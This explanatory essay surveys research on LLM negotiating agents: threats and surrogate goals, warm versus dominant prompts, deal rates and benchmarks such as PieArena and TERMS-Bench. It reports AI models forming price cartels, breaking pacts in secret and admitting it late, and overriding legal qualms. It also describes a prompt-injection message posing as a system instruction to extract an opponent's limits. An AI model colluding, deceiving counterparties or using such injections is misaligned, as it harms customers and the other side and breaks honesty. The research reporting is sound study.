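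### Threatening to inflict a loss

A buyer threatened with a walkout can lose only the deal, but some threats put more at stake. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of a businesswoman, Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he withdraws from the local market.

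Suppose the market is worth $400 to Bob and the advertisements would cost him $1,000 in lost sales. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she'll run them after a refusal, refusing costs him $500 on average. That is more than $400, so he should withdraw. But suppose he also thinks there is a 20% chance that she'll run them even if he withdraws. Withdrawing then reduces his expected loss from $500 to $200, a saving of only $300, and he should stay. The general rule is to yield if

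(q − r) × H > X,

where H is the harm, X is the value of what the threatener demands, q is the chance of harm after a refusal and r is the chance of harm after compliance. Alice can raise q by committing herself to run the advertisements, since otherwise she has no reason to spend $100 once Bob has refused. She also has to keep r low, and for that Bob must trust her.

Vending-Bench Arena, the multiplayer version of Vending-Bench, is one of the few benchmarks that let one model harm a rival's business. Models run competing vending machines at the same location, and a model can take a rival's customers by cutting prices or become its wholesaler and control what it pays for stock. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the arena's instructions threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Any aggression is therefore a response to considerable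 pressure from the prompt.

Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six arena games it played. A cartel is an agreement among sellers to keep prices high, at the direct expense of customers. Threats matter to a cartel because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others, so the agreement holds only if members expect to suffer for doing so.

A hypothetical example shows how long a price war must last to deter cheating. Suppose two machines each earn $15 a day while both keep to the agreed price. If one secretly cuts its prices, it earns $20 a day until the other notices, and then a price war leaves each earning $5 a day. The cheater gains $5 for each day of secrecy and loses $10 for each day of war. After a week of secrecy it is $35 ahead, so the war must last at least four days to make cheating unprofitable. There isn't time for that in the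 last few days of the year, so the agreement should collapse near the end, as threats do in the final rounds of a repeated sale.

Miranda's *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (2026), a news account of an earlier post by Andon Labs, reports that in one game Opus 5 promised Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that their pact would last all year. Opus 5 broke the pact 12 days later without saying so and waited another week before admitting it. In another game, Opus 5 proposed by email to stop the price war while planning to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products. The article reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* takes the same counts from the Andon Labs post.

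These counts don't adjust for how many pacts each model entered, and a model that enters more has more to break. Opus 5 was always looking for agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused at least some of its proposals and repeatedly reported them to the management. Even so, a rival who knew the record would have good reason to distrust Opus 5, which would also weaken its threats. In the rule above, each broken promise raises r, the chance of being hurt despite complying.

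Miranda writes that Opus 5 used threats and bribes to maintain pacts. His example is closer to a bribe. Acting as a wholesaler, Opus 5 offered rivals a discount on bulk purchases if they kept to its retail prices. Suppose a rival can buy cans elsewhere at $1.20, or from Opus 5 at $1.00 if it charges customers $2.50. At $2.50 it sells 20 cans a day and makes $30. If it gives up the discount and charges $2.20, it sells 28 cans but makes only $28. The rival should accept the condition, which leaves it better off than if Opus 5 had never made the offer.

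The same discount becomes a threat once the rival has no other cheap supplier. If the only other source charged $2.00 a can, a rival that left the arrangement and still charged $2.50 would see its profit fall from $30 a day to $10. The wholesaler could therefore demand nearly $20 a day more before the rival did better by leaving. Claude Fable 5 had a similar plan. In reasoning quoted in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it saw a chance to profit from a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It was preparing to make a later threat credible, though it hadn't threatened anyone yet. A count of threatening messages wouldn't include this preparation.

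TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 at one point recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar coordination, including splitting the products between sellers or setting minimum prices. Miranda likewise describes it as refusing to collude at first on ethical grounds and then relenting.

Other Claude models behaved differently, and newer ones were not consistently better or worse, so a finding about one model is little help in predicting how the next one from the same company will behave. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models. Fable 5, tested soon afterwards, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would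 still appear about one time in ten. Opus 5 came next, with cartels in all six arena games, followed by Opus 5.5, which considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

It's also unclear whether Opus 5's conduct made it money. Miranda mentions its record balance of $11,182 alongside the pacts and betrayals, but Andon Labs lists that figure as its score in the single-player test. Lies to suppliers could have contributed to that score, but cartels couldn't, because the test has no rivals to threaten or collude with. In the four later arena games, none of the three models colluded, and their average final balances were $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Those games had different players, so they don't show what Opus 5 would have earned without its pacts.

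Outside these market games, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that coercion was harder to elicit from models than persuasion or deception, and that its effects were less consistent. But most of the models that did coerce made explicit threats.

### Redirecting a threat at something harmless

An agent's owner may want to limit the damage when the agent refuses a threat and the other side carries it out. The owner can give the agent a *surrogate goal*, something the owner doesn't care about but the agent protects as if the owner did. For example, Bob could tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent withdraw, but Bob loses nothing if she does it.

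This example uses the earlier figures and assumes that the agent gives in to 60% of threats and that Alice carries out half of those it refuses. With ordinary threats, Bob loses the $400 market 60% of the time and suffers $1,000 of harm 20% of the time, an average cost of $240 + $200 = $440. If Alice switches to threats of burning money, his average cost falls to $240. Alice is no worse off, because she wins the market and spends her $100 as often as before.

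This works only if the agent treats the two kinds of threat alike. If it gave in to only 10% of the threats to burn money, Alice would go back to advertisements. If it gave in to 90%, Bob would lose the market more often than before. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore test how closely a language model's response to a surrogate threat matches its response to an ordinary, or "default", threat.

Each of the 101 purpose-written scenarios contains a default threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount, and the model either gives in or doesn't. Another version of each scenario contains a threat to do something that affects neither the owner's real interests nor the surrogate goal. In a separate set of scenarios without threats, the model could act to stop money from being burned. These scenarios check that the model doesn't start protecting other people's money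 as an end in itself.

The researchers compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- **A prompt** that explains the idea and asks the model to adopt it, with examples of what counts as a surrogate threat.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training, on pairs made of a surrogate threat and the answer that the original model gave to the matching default threat.
- **Three separate steps**, in which the model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the default threat, and finally answers the rewritten version.
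- **The same three steps with a fine-tuned translator** doing the rewriting.

Each step of the three-step method starts a new conversation, so the model that makes the final decision never sees the surrogate threat, which is a threat to burn money, or any discussion of surrogate goals. If it did, it might reason that burning money hurts nobody and refuse to give in. With perfect detection and rewriting, the model would respond to surrogate threats exactly as it does to default threats. Occasional mistakes would make the match approximate. If a model gives in to 60% of default threats and would normally give in to 10% of threats to burn money, missing one surrogate threat in ten lowers the rate at which it gives in to surrogate threats from 60% to 55%.

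Fine-tuning and one of the three-step methods matched the default responses about equally well, and both did far better than the simple prompt. The three-step approach had the fewest side effects, as expected, since it sends scenarios without a surrogate threat to the unchanged model. The prompt and fine-tuning both had strong unwanted effects for some models on some tests, which included standard measures of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness.

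The experiment differs greatly from a real negotiation because the model can only yield or refuse. It can't make a counteroffer, ask for proof or threaten in return. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. The results measure whether a model responds consistently to two kinds of threat, so a model that gave in to every threat, including ones that should be refused according to the calculations above, could score perfectly.

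Even if the agent yields equally to both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to yield to default threats, though this changes how it behaves towards someone who ignores the surrogate goal. Alice must also believe that the agent really has the goal. In an anonymous text exchange, an agent's claim that it hates to see money burned is no easier to check than a seller's claim about the lowest price she will accept.

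## What happens when agents are told to be tough or warm

A tournament between different models can't show whether toughness wins, because the tougher model may also plan better or keep better track of its own limit. Researchers can hold capability fixed by changing only the instructions given to one model, so any difference in results has to come from the instructions. Takenami and colleagues did this for only the opening price, while other researchers have done it for an agent's whole manner.

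### A competition between prompts

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 278 people each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent and entered them in a round-robin tournament. The entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan's (2026) announcement of the study's publication in *PNAS*. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with the randomness turned down so that it would follow its instructions closely.

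In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations, two for every pair of agents in each exercise, presumably one in each role. The agents knew they could walk away. They earned nothing if a sale failed, and 500 points each out of a possible 3,500 if a contract negotiation failed.

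GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on two scales. *Warmth* meant acting friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs. *Dominance* meant acting firmly or forcefully and advocating for one's own interests. One of the researchers also rated a random fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance (1 is perfect agreement).

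Dominance in this sense is broader than hardball, and threats and lies have no separate score. The definition given to GPT-4.5 includes setting anchors and using one's outside option, so a polite prompt with a good plan for the opening offer can score high.

### More deals on slightly worse terms

Vaccaro and colleagues fitted the same equation to each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

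Each coefficient is the change in the outcome associated with one more point of warmth or dominance. For reaching a deal, the outcome is measured in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a deal. An agent's own result is measured in dollars in the negotiations over a table and a chair, and in points in the contract negotiations. An asterisk marks a coefficient that differs from zero at the 5% level.

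| Exercise | Warmth: log odds of a deal | Warmth: own result, all negotiations | Warmth: own result, completed deals | Dominance: log odds of a deal | Dominance: own result, all negotiations | Dominance: own result, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.02* | 0.12* | −0.12* | 0.004 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chair | 0.01* | 0.06* | −0.02 | 0.003 | 0.06* | 0.08* |
| Employment | 0.01* | 2.23* | −0.66* | −0.001 | 0.52 | 0.56* |
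| Rental | 0.01* | 4.52* | −1.79* | −0.002 | −0.33 | 0.20 |

Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises. In the chair exercise, the average deal rate was 68%, and 50 more points of warmth would raise it to about 78%. The printed coefficient is rounded, so the true figure could be from 73% to 82%. When warmer agents reached a deal, they got less out of it in three of the four exercises.

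In the rental contract, warm agents scored less per deal but higher overall because they completed more deals. An agent averaged roughly 2,700 points from a completed deal and got 500 from a failed one, so each extra deal was worth about 2,200. A 50-point increase in warmth lowered an agent's score by about 90 points per completed deal. An agent could make up that loss by raising its deal rate from 63% to 66%, and warm agents' deal rates rose by more than that.

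This trade-off depends on how bad an impasse is. If a failed negotiation had left each side with 2,500 points, an extra deal would have added only about 200, and the same warmth would not have been worthwhile. The competition penalized impasse heavily in its contract negotiations and in its furniture sales, where a failed deal earned nothing.

Each additional point of warmth also went with 6.76 more points of joint value in the employment exercise and 10.43 more in the rental one. Among completed deals, the effect disappeared (0.06 and −0.14, neither distinguishable from zero), so warm agents were no better at trading a concession on one issue for a gain on another. They created more value on average because they reached a deal more often, and a failed negotiation left the two sides with only 1,000 points between them. Dominance slightly reduced the joint value of completed deals, by 0.13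 points in the employment exercise and 0.34 in the rental one.

The evidence that dominance helps is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but the coefficient is clearly positive only in the chair and employment contract exercises. When failed negotiations are included, it is clearly positive only for the chair. Dominance didn't noticeably change the deal rate in any exercise, so firmness, at least in this broad sense, did not make the other side walk away.

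### Who benefits from a warm agent

The researchers also ran the regressions with the opponent's scores included. For each extra point of warmth in its opponent, an agent gained $0.27 in the table sale, $0.09 in the chair sale, 2.97 points in the employment exercise and 6.50 points in the rental exercise. All four gains are larger than those from the agent's own warmth. This makes sense because both sides gain when they avoid an impasse, but the warm agent then gives up a little more in the deal.

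Warmth would therefore look like a weakness in a contest that scores only shares of completed deals, as PieArena's ranking does, and like a strength in one that scores average earnings, even if the agents behaved identically in both.

Curhan, one of the researchers, concludes in MIT Sloan's announcement that a negotiator dealing with an AI agent "may still need to act like a human". The results fit that view, but they could also occur because a prompt that stresses empathy leads an agent to concede sooner. Conceding sooner produces more deals on worse terms, whether or not the other agent responds to kindness.

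The satisfaction ratings slightly support the more mundane explanation. After each negotiation, the agents rated it on a standard questionnaire. Across all negotiations, facing an agent with 50 more points of warmth raised the rating by between a quarter and half a point. In completed deals, where ratings were around 5.7, it added at most 0.02. The ratings depended mostly on whether the agents reached a deal, rather than on the other agent's manner. To settle the question, an experimenter could fix the sequence of offers and vary only the wording around them.

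Holding the model fixed doesn't fully isolate the effect of warmth, because nobody assigned it to the entrants at random, and someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a more careful one. Some prompts were bad, and one table agent closed only 9% of its negotiations. But a few bad prompts can't fully explain the result, because warmth also raised the deal rate in the final, where every agent closed at least 39%. The two scores together explain at most 1% of the variation in agents' earnings from one negotiation to the next, leaving much to the rest of the prompt, the opponent and luck.

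### Four sellers of the same chair

Vaccaro and colleagues print one chair negotiation for each combination of high and low scores, always with the agent under study as the seller. A furniture store would buy the chair for $40 and sells similar ones for $120, so any price in between is better for both sides than dealing with the store, and the surplus is $80.

| Seller | Warmth | Dominance | Prices the seller asked | Result |
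|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | $100, $90, $85 | Sold for $80 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | $150, $135, $130, $128, $126 | Sold for $126, with a cushion |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | $150, $140, $140 | No deal |
| Loser | 0 | 0 | $200 throughout | No deal |

The entrant behind *The Art of the Deal* told the agent to use ruthless tactics, lie about deadlines, invent facts, attack the other side personally and issue ultimatums. In the published transcript of a sale, the buyer offered $125 for a chair, $5 more than the store charged. The agent called this too low and demanded $140. The buyer went back down to $120. By then the agent had twice mentioned that the store would pay only $40 for the chair, but it called the offer laughable and said it would take $140 or keep the chair, and the buyer left for the store.

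By refusing $125, the agent lost $85 compared with its outside option. Its last message was therefore a threat rather than a warning, and the buyer had enough information to recognize this. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from the agent *The Art of the Deal*, which struggled to claim value because of these impasses.

This buyer should have turned down even a courteous seller who stopped at $140, so the insults don't necessarily explain the lost sale. *Therapist 2.0* also opened at $150. It asked about the buyer's plans for the chair, sympathized with the tight budget, and lowered its price by $15, $5, $2 and $2. The shrinking concessions suggested that the agent was close to its lowest acceptable price, but it was still more than $80 above it. The buyer agreed to $126, which violated its limit unless the cushion was worth $6.

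The instructions for *Therapist 2.0* put rapport above every other goal. They also tell the agent to make an extreme first offer, never to reveal its limit and to use whatever it learns "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". MIT Sloan describes the agent as effective at closing deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving a good impression.

Warmth and dominance are separate scales, and an agent can be high on both, so "nice beats tough" is too simple a reading of the competition. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether the two interact, for instance whether dominance helps only warm agents. The interaction was statistically significant in one of 24 regressions on negotiation outcomes, about what chance alone would produce. As far as these data show, the effects of warmth and dominance are additive.

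The agent *Mr. Nice Guy* was warm but not firm. It asked for $100, and the buyer, apparently confused, suggested a price closer to the store's $120. The agent then dropped its price to $90, in effect turning down a better offer than its own, and ended with half of the surplus.

The scores have a weakness because they describe the prompt a person wrote, and an agent can behave very differently. *Loser*'s entire prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", which GPT-4.5 reasonably rated 0 for dominance. In the sale, however, the agent refused to move from $200 and was the most rigid of the four.

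### Success by other means

The success of two of the best-performing agents had little to do with either scale. *NegoMate*, the overall winner, wrote a long private analysis before bargaining, covering its goals, its walkaway point and what the other side probably wanted. It earned the most points in the contract exercises and the second-highest satisfaction ratings. In the printed example of its chair sale, it planned to go no lower than $100 and sold at $100, which gave it 75% of the surplus.

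*Inject+Voss* tricked its opponents into revealing their limits. It sent a message, worded like a system instruction, that asked the other agent to list its first, second, and best and final offers, with a promise that the answers "will not be visible to me". In the printed transcript of one sale, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120. *Inject+Voss* accepted the $120, taking the whole surplus in two messages.

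This trick, a form of *prompt injection*, is simply a false claim. *Inject+Voss*, which used it, came second among all agents in value claimed. But it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall rank because the competition also scored satisfaction. The trick depends on the opponent accepting the false claim, and newer models may be less likely to do so than GPT-4o-mini.

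### Insults and begging in 2024

An earlier experiment by Bianchi and colleagues had less variety but allowed a cleaner comparison. They added a short persona to GPT-4's ordinary instructions for the three NegotiationArena games. They told the "cunning" version to be sly and to humiliate and insult its opponent, and the "desperate" version to fake desperation and beg. The first player was always GPT-4 without a persona, and the second was cunning, desperate or also plain. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

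When the two players divided $100, a plain second player never got more than half. A cunning second player won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about $49, much the same as the plain player's, because it often won a large share and sometimes got nothing. For example, a player that gets $65 in three games out of four and nothing in the fourth averages just under $49. The win rate leaves out the games where the player gets nothing, because they count as ties.

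Feigned desperation did better, raising payoffs by up to about 20% against plain GPT-4. This is odd under bargaining theory, because a desperate buyer has a poor outside option, and a self-interested seller who believes the story should hold out for more. GPT-4 evidently responded generously to the pleading, or at least didn't exploit the claimed weakness.

Newer models also did no worse as hard-pressed sellers than as sought-after ones in Shah and colleagues' house sales. But those sellers weren't pretending to be hard-pressed, and each bargained with a copy of itself, so this wasn't a repeat of the begging experiment. The 20% figure is best treated as a result for one model from 2023.

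The personas also combine several behaviors. The cunning one mixes scheming with abuse, so its results can't isolate the effect of the insults. A desperate agent that invents a hardship to get a better price is making a false claim about its own position, however humbly it does so, which means desperation is hardly the opposite of hardball here.

### Greed and sabotage in larger groups

When a negotiation has more than two parties, one agent's instructions can affect bystanders. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi and colleagues had language models play stakeholders who negotiate several issues at once. In these "scoreable games," each player has a private score for every possible outcome. The researchers made some players greedy and others adversarial to see how they would affect the group.

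The difference between greedy and adversarial players matters when judging hardball tactics. A greedy player wants a bigger share but still needs the others to agree, so it has a reason to stop pushing before the deal collapses. An adversarial player can be satisfied with a collapse. The two can look alike. In *The Art of the Deal*, the agent that refused $125 had been told to win, but a saboteur could have refused in the same words.

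### What a written style leaves open

When an agent bluffs and threatens because it was told to, that shows the model follows instructions, but not what it would do if merely asked to sell a chair. The competition data instead reflect the entrants' own habits. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. After seeing their first-round results, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average, although warmth had been associated with higher earnings in that round and dominance had made no clear difference.

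Style instructions do not always have much effect. They made only a small difference in Project Deal, a marketplace where Anthropic's Claude models traded on people's behalf.

Language models that aren't told to be tough or warm may be milder than agents designed to win. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multi-player trading games. The language models tended to bargain conservatively. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals, which the other players frequently refused, but still earned the most. The refusals can't have reduced their earnings much overall, whereas *The Art of the Deal* lost its only buyer through a single refusal.

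## Walking away: failed deals and bad deals

A negotiator who refuses an offer may lose a good deal or avoid a bad one. The deal rate counts both kinds of refusal as failures, so it can't show whether a tough model walks away too often or a soft model walks away too rarely.

### Three outcomes behind one rate

The bicycle seller's floor is 40 and the buyer's ceiling is 60, so they miss a worthwhile deal if they part without a sale. If the shop offers the seller 65, no price suits both of them, and they are right to part. If the buyer pays 65 anyway, that is a limit violation, but the sale still counts as a success in the deal rate.

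Suppose two models each negotiate 100 sales, and an acceptable price exists in only 70 of them:

| | Careful model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Good deals | 66 | 64 |
| Missed deals | 4 | 6 |
| Right to leave | 30 | 6 |
| Bad deals | 0 | 24 |
| Deal rate | 66% | 88% |

The eager model has the higher deal rate, but it makes fewer good deals and 24 bad ones. In Bergemann and colleagues' round-robin, a third of the products had no bargaining range, so a perfect negotiator would have closed only 67% of the sales.

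### How many lost deals toughness can pay for

When an acceptable deal always exists and nobody goes past their own limit, a negotiator's average payoff, as a fraction of the available surplus, is

expected payoff = deal rate × surplus share.

An impasse counts as zero, so a tough agent can score lower overall than a milder one even if it wins more of the surplus in the deals it closes. A tough agent that wins 75% of the surplus but closes 70% of its matches averages 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the surplus per match. A milder one that wins 55% and closes 98% averages 0.55 × 0.98 = 0.539. Over many bicycle sales with a surplus of 20 each, they would average 10.5 and 10.8.

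Setting the two payoffs equal gives the deal rate at which the tough agent breaks even:

break-even deal rate = mild deal rate × mild share / tough share = 0.98 × 0.55 / 0.75 = 71.9%.

As an agent's share grows, each further gain of the same size makes up for fewer lost deals. An agent that raises its share from 50% to 55% breaks even if it loses 9% of its deals, but one that goes from 75% to 80% breaks even if it loses only 6%.

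Tough bargaining hurts the other side much more than the agent that uses it. The tough agent earns only 0.014 less than the mild one, but its opponents average 0.175, compared with 0.441 for the mild agent's opponents. A company that looks only at its own agent's earnings might hardly notice its opponents' losses.

Bergemann and colleagues trained a small seller to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The seller got a larger share when it made a deal, but at that share it needed a deal rate of 65% to break even. Its deal rate was only 49%, and its expected payoff fell from 0.38 to 0.28.

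The formula assumes that the lost deals were of average size. A high demand is more likely to ruin a deal with a small surplus, because it leaves the other side with little or nothing. If the 30% of matches where the tough agent failed to reach a deal held only 15% of the total surplus, it would earn 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.638 and easily beat the mild agent.

Bad deals can also reverse the ranking. If a fraction q of negotiations has an acceptable deal, and a negotiator wrongly agrees in a fraction f of the others at an average loss of L, then

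expected payoff = q × deal rate × surplus share − (1 − q) × f × L,

with L measured as a fraction of a typical surplus. Suppose half the negotiations have no acceptable deal. If the mild agent wrongly agrees in 10% of those and loses 0.3 each time, its payoff is 0.255. A tough agent that always leaves them earns 0.263.

### Missed deals in PieArena

Every case in PieArena's cross-play has a bargaining range, so an impasse is always a missed deal. In base mode, Zhu and colleagues found deal rates from 78.9% for ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The last column below is deal rate multiplied by share. It is only approximate, because the total surplus varies between deals.

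| Model | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 58.2% | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.5% | 55.3% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 54.7% | 0.52 |
| Grok 3 | 93.3% | 49.7% | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 78.9% | 40.3% | 0.32 |

ERNIE 4.5 had the most impasses of the 13 models and also the smallest share. If hard bargaining caused impasses, the models with the most impasses should win larger shares when they do agree, so ERNIE 4.5's failures look more like incompetence than toughness. Some may even be clerical errors, because both sides must write down identical terms.

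A model's deal rate also depends on its opponents. Each model played 432 matches, and ERNIE 4.5 failed to close a deal in about 91 of them. If those failures were spread evenly over its 12 opponents, each opponent would have had seven or eight, enough to lower its deal rate by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 failed to close a deal in only 3.9% of its matches, so a large share of its failures may have come from playing ERNIE 4.5.

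Business students who bargained with GPT-5 closed deals at a similar rate, reaching agreement in 82 of 89 property sales (92%) and 51 of 55 job negotiations (93%).

### Bad deals and bad arithmetic

Zhu and colleagues also checked how often a model's deals were at least as good as its outside option. For most models, 99% to 100% of deals were. The exceptions in base mode were Grok 3 at 98.0%, GPT-4.1 at 97.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 97.5% and ERNIE 4.5 at 95.0%.

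The researchers suggest that these models may be too eager to close, but their data fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the models couldn't work out what their deals were worth. After each multi-issue agreement, the models had to calculate its value to them. The same four models got between 5% and 45% of their answers right, while the other nine got at least 80% right. In the price-only case, where a negotiator can compare the offer directly with its limit, no model's compliance fell below 99%.

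A high deal rate can hide bad deals. In the multi-issue cases, GPT-4.1 closed 96.5% of its matches both with and without pro mode's extra planning steps. But with those steps, its compliance fell from 96.8% to 89.6%, so about 29 of its 278 deals left it worse off than walking away. Zhu and colleagues think the longer context may overload some models when they have to calculate.

### A sale that nobody should agree to

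Zhu and colleagues used a land sale as a screening test. No deal is acceptable to both sides, although their price limits overlap. The buyer insists on complete freedom to use the site, and the seller will sell only if its current use continues. Neither will give way for any amount of money. A model that treats the dispute as a matter of price will keep haggling and may eventually agree to something one side had ruled out.

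Of the 232 models that took this test, 83 (36%) made at least one deal they should have refused in six runs. Passing requires six runs without a mistake, which is a strict standard, since a model that correctly walks away 95% of the time would still fail about one time in four. Passing also doesn't necessarily show good judgement rather than an inability to reach a deal, because a model that never agrees to anything would pass and fail only in the job negotiation that followed.

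### A scripted opponent that never takes offence

When two language models reach an impasse, it is hard to tell which one caused it. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in TERMS-Bench by scripting the opponent. Before each episode, a program gives the opponent a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. GPT-5.2 writes the opponent's messages but doesn't affect its prices or decisions. Of the 1,800 episodes, 1,200 have a range of prices both sides could accept and 600 don't.

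The scripted opponent never accepts a price beyond its own limit. Within that limit, it becomes more likely to accept as the offer improves and the deadline approaches. If it doesn't accept, it may walk away, but only when the round number k is at least k_walk and the current offer violates its limit. The probability is then

ω = σ(φ₀ + φ₁ × shortfall + φ₂ × elapsed time),

where σ is the same logistic function as in PieArena's ranking. The shortfall is the distance between the offer and the opponent's limit, divided by the width of the permitted price range. The φ terms are fixed weights.

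Suppose the bicycle seller follows this script, with a floor of 40 and permitted prices from 0 to 100. If a buyer offers 35, the shortfall is 0.05, so she may leave once the early rounds are over. If he offers 41 and refuses to move, she may keep refusing until time runs out, but she will never walk out, however rude his messages are. Many people did leave out of pride when they faced the hard-bargaining program in *Deal or No Deal?*. Tough bargaining therefore probably leads to fewer walkouts in TERMS-Bench than it would with people.

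Zhang and colleagues compared 13 language models with simple programs that give up a fixed part of their remaining room with every offer. These are some of the results from the episodes where a deal was possible:

| Negotiator | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Payoff with impasses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 0.606 |
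| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 0.189 |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 0.387 |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 0.273 |

Twelve of the 13 models closed between 95.1% and 99.9% of the possible deals, but their payoffs ranged from 0.522 to 0.694, almost entirely because they won different shares. Doubao closed more deals than any other model but had the lowest payoff of the twelve.

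GLM-5.1 won the largest share per deal, but its deal rate of 95.1% was just short of the 96.3% it needed to match Claude Opus 4.6's payoff. The difference in payoff is within the margin of error.

The program that conceded only 1% of its room at a time lost more deals than the one that conceded 30%, and it also got less from the deals it closed. Stubbornness did not even buy it a better price. (A program's results also depend on when it accepts the other side's offers, so its slow concessions may not be the only cause.)

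GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of the worthwhile deals. Targeted training can help a weak negotiator. Zhu and colleagues give the example of *AgreeMate*, a 2024 project by Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally that taught language models to haggle.

### What a clean record of refusals leaves out

Only one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, made a deal in the 600 TERMS-Bench episodes without a bargaining range, and it did so once. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test using price data for Amazon products on 11 of the models, none made such a deal.

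This record is partly due to the script. Suppose the buyer's ceiling is 40, the seller's floor is 65, and the buyer offers 50. The offer exceeds the buyer's own limit, but he avoids a loss because the seller refuses. GLM-5.1 sometimes made such offers in these episodes, even though it never ended up with a bad deal. An episode can also end correctly because the script ends the negotiation or the rounds run out. Zhang and colleagues separately measured how often a model recognized that no deal was possible and rejected, and the rates varied widely between models.

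A version of the test with business costs was much harder on GPT-4o-mini. Here a merchant's profit is

profit = n × (v − p − c) − h,

where n is the number of items, v the resale value of each, p the price paid, c the cost of delivering one and h a fixed overhead. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of these negotiations, yet 32.6% of its closed deals lost money. In the plain price negotiations it had never broken its limit. A model can therefore be too cautious and still make bad deals, and as in PieArena, the trouble appeared when judging an offer took several steps of arithmetic. Over 192 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini left 80% of the feasible profit unclaimed, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6.

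All 13 models also won less surplus when the tone of the script's messages revealed its stance than when the messages gave little away, with losses of 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. The revealing messages should have helped, because they were accurate and did not change the script's offers. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining.

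### When everyone can see the whole surplus

Recent models had high deal rates in TERMS-Bench, but they may still waste good deals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found large losses among even newer models when the rules of trade and the information available changed.

In their double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit a single sealed price without discussion. A program matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The researchers ran 30 such markets under several information conditions, with copies of the same model in all six roles.

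In the "coarse" condition, each agent knows its own limit and how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. In the "full" condition, it also knows everyone's exact values and costs. The figures show the total gains from trade as a percentage of the maximum:

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
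| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Under full information, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 missed more than a third of the possible gains. The pairs the auction formed could have produced over 99% of those gains, but trades failed because buyers bid less than sellers asked.

The bicycle sale shows why knowing more can make this worse. If the seller knows that the buyer can pay 60, she may ask 55, and if he knows that she can accept 40, he may bid 45. With sealed prices, the sale then fails, though both would have gained from it. As in the last round of a repeated sale, any price from 40 to 60 would be stable if both chose it, but they have no way to know which one to choose. With full information, all ten models set prices further above their costs as sellers, and nine of the ten bid further below their values as buyers.

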